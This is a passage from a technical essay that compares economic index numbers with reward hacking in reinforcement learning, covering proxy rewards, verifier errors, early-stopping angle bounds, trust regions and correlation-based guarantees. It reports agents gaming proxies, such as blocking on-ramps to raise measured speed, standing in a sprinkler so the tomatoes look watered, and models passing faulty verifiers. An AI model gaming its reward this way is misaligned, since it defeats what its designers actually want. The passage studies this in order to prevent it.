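For example, the household with W = x₁x₂ chose (3, 7) at prices (7, 3), spending 42. At those prices (5, 2) costs 41 and (4, 4) costs 40, so the household must like both less than (3, 7). The values of W confirm this: 21 for (3, 7), 10 for (5, 2) and 16 for (4, 4). But ranking by cost puts (5, 2) above (4, 4), although the household prefers (4, 4). The test doesn't cover that pair, because the household chose neither bundle at those prices.

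Designers cannot easily use this solution. The prices (7, 3) are supporting weights for W at (3, 7), but the supporting weights can differ at other points because W is curved. If W is linear over policies, a policy that gives every action some probability has only one set of supporting weights, the true reward, apart from changes that do not affect the ranking. A proxy that was right about every comparison with one such policy would therefore be right about comparisons between any two policies.

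We can still compare a single pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition particularly strict. Its own proof of unhackability shows only that the best policy for the repaired proxy has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. That is enough for someone deciding whether to replace the reference policy with the other, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the policies in between.

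### Which policies training visits

Unhackability is sufficient but not necessary to avoid harm from maximising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. Two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only about a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead. The existence of that policy makes the rewards hackable but does no harm, and training is very unlikely to find it.

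The symmetry is hard to remove. Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises does not remove it, because any hackable pair is already a two-step sequence of this kind. Simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return can also cause problems, because training may find them early and lead the designer to trust the proxy before the true return falls. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them. Other researchers have sought guarantees that apply only to moves of limited size, or to proxies that correlate with the true reward.

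For one kind of training, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training itself passes through a pair of policies that shows hacking. They study language models that receive a reward of 1 when an automatic check, the verifier, accepts their answer, for example because a piece of code passes its tests. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts an answer, which is the proxy return, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The true return is then p(1 − q). They model training as a smooth climb up the exact gradient of p. At some point in training the proxy return rises while the true return falls exactly when, at some moment,

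p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

The left side is how much the probability of a correct answer falls because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is how much it rises because more answers are accepted. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42. If q rises to 0.4 instead, it falls to 0.36.

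A training run can meet such a condition even if it ends with a better policy than it started with. In the three-action example, gradient ascent on the proxy from the uniform policy at first takes probability mainly from *a*, and the true return rises from 1.67 to slightly above 2. Then the remaining probability of *b* moves to *c*, and the true return falls back towards 2 while the proxy return continues to rise.

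The designer cannot tell from the training record whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and verifier decisions would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so someone has to check some of the answers independently. In their experiment with a language model, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

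### Reward errors that help training

The order in which a proxy ranks policies can also be a poor guide to how well training on it works. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient training, the usual method for language models, and found that some errors in the reward speed up progress on the true reward. They start from a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of possible answers and exact gradients. Each answer has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the answers have no features in common, the score of answer y changes at the rate

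π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the current average reward. An answer gains quickly only if it is both better than average and already common.

In one example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad answers with rewards of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0, so the best answer's score initially grows at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.4. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and stays there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average falls to −0.9. The best answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre one's falls at 0.05, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove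 that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They sort errors by their effect on this process:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High reward for a bad answer | harmful: training may settle on it |
| Middling reward for a bad answer that is common at the start | harmful: training may stall on it |
| Wrong reward that is below the starting average | benign: the answer loses probability anyway |
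| Wrong reward for an answer that is very rare at the start | benign: it hardly affects the gradient |
| Low reward for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | beneficial: training does not stall on it |

The beneficial proxy is hackable with the true reward. Going from always giving the mediocre answer to an even mix of the best answer and a bad one raises the proxy return from −1 to 0 and lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0. Conversely, multiplying every reward by 0.01 changes no ranking but makes this kind of training a hundred times slower, unless the designer rescales the rewards. So we need to know how a proxy orders policies to judge whether a rise in its return means that W has risen, and we also need to know the starting policy and the training method to choose a reward to train on.

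Partial credit is a practical case. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts with two formatting constraints, and counted an answer as correct only if it satisfied both. One proxy reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model trained with partial credit learned only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

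Shang and colleagues also tested whether correct ordering predicts good results in RLHF. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. The researchers trained four language models, with one to three billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the language model's starting average, since such answers should lose probability anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

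## Small changes, large changes and the edge of the feasible set

Almost every proxy is hackable with the true reward, so a designer cannot expect every policy change that raises the proxy to raise the true reward too. Similarly, a change of bundle that raises the total value at given prices is not always an improvement, but economists have an exact result for very small changes. For goods, this result no longer holds exactly as the change grows, because W is curved. Linear rewards have no curvature, so the problem arises instead when the policy reaches the boundary of the feasible set.

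### A tiny change in a chosen bundle

Suppose a household has bought its best affordable bundle at prices p, and the bundle then changes by a tiny amount dx. According to Fleurbaey, the household is better off exactly when p·dx is positive, provided that W is differentiable and the bundle contains some of every good. If λ is what the last unit of money adds to W at such a bundle, whichever good it buys, one more unit of good i adds λpᵢ to W, so

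dW = λ p·dx.

A rise in the total at the old prices doesn't by itself show whether a larger change is an improvement, but it is enough to show that a tiny change is one, because W and its tangent are practically the same over so short a distance.

W has to be differentiable because the test fails at a kink. Someone who drinks coffee and milk only in equal parts has W = min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the amount of coffee and x₂ the amount of milk. At (4, 4) and prices (1, 1), adding 0.2 of coffee and removing 0.1 of milk raises the weighted total by 0.1 but lowers W from 4 to 3.9.

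The test can also fail when the household buys none of a good, usually because the good is not worth its price. One more unit then adds less than λpᵢ to W, and the total overstates its value. For example, let W = x₁(x₂ + 10), with prices (1, 1) and 8 to spend. The household buys (8, 0), where another unit of the first good would add 10 to W and another unit of the second only 8. Exchanging 0.1 units of the first good for 0.11 units of the second raises the total from 8 to 8.01, but W falls from 80 to 79.87.

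This error can make the total overstate the change in W but not understate it, because the quantity of a good that the household doesn't consume can only go up. A tiny change that lowers the total therefore still lowers W. By Diewert's count there are billions of distinct commodities, so every real household consumes only a tiny fraction of them. The error does no harm while the household makes its own exchanges, since it would refuse the one above, but it matters when someone else decides, as when a government replaces part of a cash benefit with goods in kind.

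### Curvature and larger changes

The move from (4, 4) to (1, 8) halved W = x₁x₂, but it begins as an improvement. After a fraction s of the move, the bundle is (4 − 3s, 4 + 4s), the total at the old prices is 8 + s, and

W = 16 + 4s − 12s².

The gain of 4s comes from the prices, and the loss of 12s² comes from the curvature of W. Doubling the step therefore doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. W peaks at 16.33 a sixth of the way along, returns to 16 after a third, and falls to 8 at the end, even though the total at the old prices rises throughout.

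A limit on the curvature gives a limit on the safe distance. If the slope of W changes by at most c per unit of distance, a move h certainly raises W as long as

λ p·h / |h| > c|h| / 2.

The left side is the gain at the old prices per unit of distance, converted into units of W. The right side grows with the distance, because the old prices become steadily more out of date. In the example λ is 4 and c is 1, which guarantees an improvement for s below 0.32. This bound is close to the true limit of a third, but it depends on c, which the household's purchases at one set of prices do not reveal.

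### What second-order indexes add

The new prices provide some evidence about curvature, since they show how the trade-offs in W differ between the two bundles. If W is quadratic, the average of its slopes at the two bundles gives the change in W exactly. For W = x₁x₂, the slopes are (4, 4) at the first bundle, (4, 4), and (8, 1) at the second, (1, 8), so their average is (6, 2.5). The dot product of this average with the move, (−3, 4), is −18 + 10 = −8, which matches the fall in W from 16 to 8.

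But prices are only proportional to the slopes. The factor λ can differ between the two years, and we can't infer it from prices, so every index formula depends on some assumption about it. Diewert looked for formulas that are exact when the least cost of reaching each level of W has a particular form, flexible enough to approximate any smooth cost function, including its curvature. These formulas, which he called superlative, estimate the equivalent variation, which is the change in the household's budget, at the old prices, that would affect W as much as the actual change did. One of them uses the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, and another uses their arithmetic mean.

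Fleurbaey points out that these two formulas can disagree about whether the household has gained. Suppose the household with W = x₁x₂ moves from (4, 4) to (2, 7.9), with new prices of (7.9, 2). The Laspeyres index is 1.238 and the Paasche index is 0.798. Their geometric mean is 0.994, a small loss, and their arithmetic mean is 1.018, a small gain.

The disagreement comes from the unknown λ. The move is worth 1.9 at the old prices and −8 at the new prices. The arithmetic formula multiplies the new prices by 0.202 so that the old bundle costs the same in both years. The average of the two values is then positive: (1.9 − 1.62)/2 ≈ 0.14. For W = x₁x₂, the correct multiplier is 0.25, which makes the average −0.05, and W falls from 16 to 15.8. But the two purchases also fit other rankings, including some in which the household has gained.

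Fleurbaey also points out that the two formulas can disagree even when the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are both arbitrarily close to 1, but they then disagree only in near-ties. If the Laspeyres index is 1.01, the Paasche index has to lie between 0.9900 and 0.9901 for them to disagree. A more serious problem is that the formulas can agree and still be wrong. For example, both count the move from (4, 4) to (2, 9) as a gain, although the purchases also fit rankings in which it is a loss. A better approximation would not solve this problem, because the prices and quantities do not contain enough information to determine which ranking is correct.

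### Straight lines and the boundary

When the proxy and true rewards are both fixed and linear, and d moves in a straight line, every step of the same length changes the true return by the same amount. A direction that raises the true return at first therefore keeps raising it. Something else has to explain why training on a proxy can first raise the true return and then lower it.

Karwowski and colleagues use the shape of the feasible set to explain why the true return can fall as the proxy return rises. They study steepest ascent, which always moves d in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the feasible set, this is the direction of the projected proxy f, and the true return also rises if the projected angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. At the boundary, the ascent has to change direction and follow the part of f that runs along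 the boundary, which may raise or lower the true return.

In the three-action example, the true reward is (0, 3, 2), the proxy is (0, 2, 3) and f is (−5/3, 1/3, 4/3). Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent takes probability from *a* and gives a fifth of it to *b* and the rest to *c*. At (0, 0.4, 0.6) the probability of *a* reaches zero, so the policy then moves along the edge of the triangle towards *c*.

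| Stretch | Distance | Proxy return | True return | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.43 | 1.67 → 2.6 | 1.67 → 2.4 | 2.16 |
| (0, 0.4, 0.6) to (0, 0, 1) | 0.57 | 2.6 → 3 | 2.4 → 2 | 0.71 |

Both rewards rank *a* as the worst action, but they rank *b* and *c* in opposite orders. While *a* still has some probability, moving probability from it to *b* or *c* raises both expected rewards. On the edge, where *a* has zero probability, moving probability between *b* and *c* raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

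The true return can start to fall at an edge only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between f and the perpendicular to the edge. In the example, these angles are 38 and 19 degrees. If the true reward were (0, 2.4, 2.6) instead, its angle to the proxy would be only 15 degrees, and the true return would keep rising along the edge, from 2.52 to 2.6.

Larger problems have many more edges and faces, and the policy turns each time it reaches a new one. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a direct line from the start of the earlier stretch would have been steeper too, and the policy would have followed that line instead. As the gain per unit of distance falls, the policy moves at a wider angle to f. This makes a fall in the true return more likely, which is why problems tend to appear late in training.

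Even when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, maximising the proxy can give a poor result if the feasible set has an awkward shape. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a program with a valuable final goal that it can rarely reach and an intermediate goal where it can stay indefinitely. The true reward is a large number M at the final goal, and the proxy adds a reward of M/20 at the intermediate goal. If a program that pursues the final goal can be there only 1 per cent of the time, it averages about M/100 on the proxy. A program that stays at the intermediate goal averages M/20, so maximising the proxy means never pursuing the final goal.

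Real training only roughly resembles steepest ascent. In policy gradient training, probabilities approach zero without reaching it, and the path bends gradually instead of turning at an edge. This is why the true return peaked at slightly above 2, not at 2.4, under gradient ascent on the same proxy.

### The angle theorem

Suppose a designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its projected angle to the proxy is at most θ. A change of policy from d to d′ is then safe, in the sense that no reward within that angle would count it as a loss, exactly when

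R̃·(d′ − d) / |d′ − d| ≥ sin θ · |f|.

This is the main theorem of Karwowski and colleagues. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, which equals |f| cos φ, where φ is the angle between f and the move. If the true reward is at an angle of θ to the proxy, its angle with the move can be as large as φ + θ, which happens when it is tilted directly away from the move. The true return falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. So the true return does not fall for any reward within θ of the proxy as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ.

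In the example, |f| is 2.16 and sin θ is 0.62, so the threshold |f| sin θ is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance along the first stretch, which passes, but only 0.71 along the second, which fails. Some reward within 38 degrees of the proxy must therefore fall along the second stretch, and the true reward does. Moving directly from the uniform policy to (0, 0, 1) raises the proxy by 1.33 over a distance of 0.82, or 1.63 per unit, which passes. So training to the end leaves the designer better off than at the start, but worse off than stopping at the edge.

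The threshold rises with the angle, from 17 per cent of the highest possible gain per unit of distance at 10 degrees to 87 per cent at 60 degrees. Unlike the threshold for goods, it does not depend on how far the policy moves, because a proxy's error in direction is the same everywhere, whereas old prices become less accurate with distance.

The theorem's stopping rule is to end training before the first step whose gain per unit of distance is below the threshold. Under steepest ascent, every later step would also fall below it. If the possible true rewards all have the same projected length, the stopping point has the highest guaranteed true return of any point on the path. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for finding the policy with the best guarantee, whether or not it lies on the path. The objective rewards movement along f and penalises movement at right angles to f,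 with a penalty that grows with θ. If we measure movement from the uniform policy, the best point in the example is again (0, 0.4, 0.6).

Keeping the guarantee can mean giving up reward. If the proxy were exactly right, stopping at the edge would earn 2.6 instead of 3. Under the example's true reward, stopping early earns 2.4 and always taking *b* would earn 3, but no amount of training on the proxy leads to that policy.

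### Early stopping in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return falls in many small decision processes. These were grid worlds (some with a cliff to avoid), branching trees, and processes with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each one they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing it with the second in different proportions. They then found the best policy for each proxy as they weakened the regularisation, which moved the policy from near uniform to the proxy's optimum. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points.

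That percentage comes from a sample of random rewards, and a designer's real proxies may do better or worse. The drop is still common enough to worry about, though it did not occur in four out of five cases.

The stopping rule removed every drop. It also gave up a lot of true reward, between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. These are the figures for one of the two kinds of regularisation they tried, and the other gave similar ones:

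| Environment | Mean true reward lost (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 |
| Trees | 20 | 10 |
| Grid worlds | 29 | 21 |
| Grid worlds with a safe path | 41 | 36 |
| Grid worlds with a cliff | 44 | 44 |

Results varied widely around the means. With random transitions, half of the runs lost practically nothing by stopping early, but in every environment some runs lost almost everything. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. Some runs gained reward because stopping early avoided a large drop. A rough linear fit to the runs with a drop suggests that stopping early increased reward on average only when the drop was more than about a fifth of the whole range of true returns. The rule therefore suits designers for whom a fall would be much worse than a missed gain of the same size.

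In these experiments, both rewards were known, so the angle between them was too. Designers don't have that information. If their θ is too small, the rule may allow as much damage as ordinary training, while a θ that is too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

### Later tests on language models

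Karwowski and colleagues published these results in 2023, and later researchers have looked for the turning point in language models. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising n optimises the proxy more strongly without any training. Suppose the three actions of the example are the possible answers, and the model is initially equally likely to write each one. The true return is then 1.67 for n = 1, 2.11 for n = 2 and 2.19 for n = 3, and it falls slowly towards 2 as n increases further.

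Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.99th. The chance of keeping a good answer then falls from 20 per cent at n = 1 to 2 per cent at n = 20, rises to 70 per cent at n = 2,500, and falls towards zero for still larger n. The result does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models but needs to be checked.

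Their method for finding the best n requires a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In one experiment, they altered the scores so that the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, choosing less greedily among the answers gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than always keeping the one the proxy scored highest. In a more realistic test, they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its judgments to serve as proxies. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew, and stopping at the calibrated n kept the gain. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the beginning, the best choice was not to optimise it.

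Early stopping cannot help either if the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward measured surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero, so no stopping point would have been much better than the start. Geometrically, the proxy seems to have been at roughly a right angle to the true reward.

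Other methods don't use the angle and instead watch for warning signs during training. *EvalStop* (2026) ends an RLHF run after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best earlier version of the model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, this gave better results than training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, though the judge was another language model, GPT-4.

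Besides the proxy, each of these methods needs a bound on the angle, a set of true scores or an outside evaluation. Moya and colleagues prove that some extra information is necessary when rewards come from an automatic verifier. The training record does not show which accepted answers are wrong, so no correction based on it alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones.

### The right reward with the wrong state distribution

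Small and large changes can also differ even when the reward is exactly right. The return is linear in d, but training adjusts the probabilities of actions, which also changes which states the program visits. Before trying a new policy, a training method has data only from the states the old policy visited.

Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under the old policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following it from the start:

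A(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

This is the original reward after potential shaping, with V as the number for each state. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the old policy's return under A is zero, since its advantages average out to zero in every state. The return of a new policy under A is therefore its improvement over the old one:

R·d′ − R·d = Σₛ,ₐ d′(s, a) A(s, a).

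Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit this performance-difference identity to Kakade and Langford. The identity is exact for policy changes of any size, so if the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the return cannot fall, however much the frequency of visits to each state changes.

The difficulty is that the right side uses d′, the new policy's occupancy measure. Training methods usually replace its state shares with the old policy's, and calculate

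predicted gain = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a),

where d(s) is the old share of state s and π′ is the new policy. Like a total at old prices, this is right for tiny changes and can be wrong for large ones.

Suppose the delivery robot can also idle on the road, for a reward of −1 per step, while driving gives a reward of 1. The old policy always waits in the depot, but would drive if it were on the road. With γ = 0.9, the depot has value 0 and the road has value 10 under the old policy. Leaving the depot has an advantage of 9, and idling has an advantage of −1 + 9 − 10 = −2. The new policy leaves with probability ε at each step in the depot and idles with probability ε at each step on the road.

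| ε | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.9 |

The old policy is never on the road, so the prediction gives no weight to idling. For ε = 1 the predicted gain is 9, although no policy can have a return above 1. The new policy spends a tenth of its time leaving and nine tenths idling, so the identity gives the correct result, 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.9.

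Schulman and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let α be the largest change in the policy in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, and let A_max be the largest advantage in absolute value. With returns scaled as in the identity,

actual gain ≥ predicted gain − 4γ A_max α² / (1 − γ).

The penalty grows with the square of the change, as the loss from curvature does for goods. For the robot, the right side of the bound is 9ε − 324ε², which is positive for ε below about 0.028. The actual gain stays positive for ε up to 0.5, so the bound is valid but very conservative.

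Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that training with the penalty from their theorem would take very small steps. Their practical method, TRPO, maximises the predicted gain within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may be from the old one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the old policy visits. Although the theorem uses the largest divergence in any state rather than the average, the return still tended to rise steadily in their tests on simulated walking robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gave a bound that uses the average divergence and limits how much a single step can lower the return.

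The original bound is useless for language models because training usually has no discount, so γ is 1 and the penalty is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives versions that replace 1/(1 − γ) with the length of the answer, but long answers are still a problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for an answer of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) with a divergence of only 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the highest possible reward is 1.

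Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to the length of the answer. In the same example, the best bound allows an error of 8.2, or 4.1 with more detailed measurements, so it still guarantees nothing. To bring 8.2 below 1, the product of the two divergences in the formula, one for the worst token and one for the whole answer, would have to be about 67 times smaller. They also prove that limiting the average divergence does not limit the worst case, because a large change may affect only a rare context, as in the extreme example of the robot's road. Their method therefore leaves an entire answer out of the training step if the divergence is too large at any token in it.

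All these bounds apply to the reward used in training. If that reward is a proxy, they protect only the proxy return. A trust region also limits only one step at a time, so a series of small steps that each raise the proxy return can still lead from the uniform policy past (0, 0.4, 0.6) to always taking *c*.

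## Guarantees when the proxy is only correlated with the true reward

To protect the true return as well as the proxy return, a designer needs some known link between the two rewards. Correlation is easier to justify than a limit on the projected angle, because people usually choose a proxy after noticing that it tends to correlate with what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a definition and derived a guarantee from it.

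### Correlation under a reference policy

Let d be the occupancy measure of the reference policy. To standardise a reward, subtract the reference policy's return from every entry and divide by the reward's standard deviation under d. Call the standardised true reward z and the standardised proxy z̃. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 under d, and their correlation is

r = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) z(s, a) z̃(s, a).

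Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is above zero. In the three-action example with the uniform reference policy, both rewards have a mean of 5/3 and a variance of 14/9, and their covariance is 11/9. The correlation is therefore 11/14, or about 0.786.

The correlation between the same two rewards depends on the reference policy. Under (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) it is 0.47. Under (0, 0.5, 0.5) it is −1, because the rewards are alike only in giving *a* a low value, and this policy never takes *a*.

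Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training on a correlated proxy that ends with a lower true return than the reference policy had. Always taking *c* earns 2, so ending there is not hacking if the reference policy is uniform, which earns 5/3, but it is hacking if the reference policy is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which earns 2.4. This definition suits a designer who could keep using the reference policy, but it ignores missed gains, such as the return of 3 from always taking *b*.

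In the traffic simulator, the correlation between high speeds and short commutes broke down when a program was trained to maximise average speed. The program learned to block the on-ramps with the cars it controlled, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the correlation measured from human driving.

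### Splitting the true reward in two

The true reward consists of a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

z = r z̃ + √(1 − r²) e,

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under d and is uncorrelated with z̃. Let g be the standardised proxy gain of a new policy d′, so g = z̃·d′. The true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

z·d′ = r g + √(1 − r²) e·d′.

The designer can measure g but doesn't know e. What limits the damage e can do is how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence measures this:

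χ² = Σₛ,ₐ (d′(s, a) − d(s, a))² / d(s, a).

χ² is the variance, under d, of the ratio d′/d. If the new policy always takes a certain action, χ² is 1 when the reference policy takes that action half the time and 99 when it takes it once in a hundred times.

Since e has mean 0 under d, e·d′ is the covariance of e with the ratio d′/d. Part of the ratio's variation follows the proxy. That part is g z̃, its variance is g², and e is uncorrelated with it. The rest has variance χ² − g². A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so e·d′ is at least −√(χ² − g²). Therefore

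true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives this bound as the worst case over all rewards with correlation r. For any new policy, some such reward attains the bound, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the true reward. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, (g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r, is usually lower because it does not separate out the variation that follows the proxy.

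| New policy | g | χ² | Earlier bound | Sharper bound | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.748 | 0.56 | 0.363 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.069 | 2 | 0.247 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.267 | 2 | −0.773 | −0.649 | 1.069 |

At (0, 0.4, 0.6), χ² equals g² and the penalty is zero. Moving to (0, 0, 1) raises the proxy gain from 0.748 to 1.069 but lowers the guaranteed gain from 0.588 to 0.267.

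The sharper bound equals the actual gain in the first two rows because, with only three actions, just two standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.786 with the proxy. One is the true reward, and the other is about (−0.76, −0.65, 1.41). For a move towards *c*, the true reward gives the smaller gain, so the actual gain is the worst case. For a move towards *b*, the other reward gives the smaller gain, which is why always taking *b* has a negative guarantee although it is the best policy. With more actions there are many possible remainders, and the actual gain will usually be above the bound.

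The sharper bound does not certify any additional policies. A little algebra shows that both bounds are positive exactly when

g > √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

which is the angle criterion with r as the cosine of the angle. Since g can't exceed √χ², a low correlation leaves little room. For r = 0.786 the proxy gain has to be more than 62 per cent of √χ², and for r = 0.3 more than 95 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

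Correlation can also understate how good a proxy is. For the delivery robot, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, −9, 2) rank all policies the same way, but their correlation under the coin-tossing policy is only 0.79, because the potential shaping lowers it without changing the ranking. The guarantee still holds, but it is weaker than it needs to be.

### State-action pairs that the reference policy never visits

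If the new policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. This is unavoidable, because the correlation does not depend on the true reward of such a pair. Suppose the reference policy chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability and never chooses a third action, *c*, which has the highest proxy reward. The true rewards of *a* and *b* are 0 and 3 and their proxy rewards are 0 and 2, so the correlation is 1. If the true reward of *c* were −1,000, the correlation would still be 1, and training on the proxy would still choose *c*.

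A good that nobody has bought is similarly hard to value. If it was on sale, its price is an upper limit on what a first unit was worth, as it was for the household that bought (8, 0). If it was never on sale, it has no price, and including it in a total means making one up.

An action missing from the reference policy is usually like a good that was never on sale. Its absence is evidence against it only if the policy comes from people who could have taken the action and chose not to, as drivers choose not to park on an on-ramp. The gap is easier to overlook than a missing price because a learned proxy assigns a number to every state-action pair, even those never observed.

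### Experiments with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method, ORPO, which maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The occupancy measures are too large to write down, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the ratio d′/d.

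They tested ORPO in five environments. The first was the traffic simulator. The second was a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political damage restrictions cause, and the third was a diabetes simulator whose proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The fourth was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs.

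| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

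Without a penalty, training produced a worse policy than the reference policy in every environment. The usual remedy, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on changes in action probabilities, prevented the large losses but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in how much time a policy spends in each state. If the delivery robot's chance of leaving the depot rises from 1 to 10 per cent per step, its share of time spent driving rises from 8 to 47 per cent. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true return.

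In RLHF, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent if a whole answer counts as one action, which leaves only the difference between χ² and KL. The χ² result was slightly better, but the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The results in the table also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer couldn't have identified without the true reward.

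The later method, Max-Min, maximises the sharper bound. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* compares it with ORPO in the same environments. The paper standardises the worst-case scores so that the reference policy scores 0, and calculates each one using the value of r that Max-Min used in training.

| Environment | Assumed r | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
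|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
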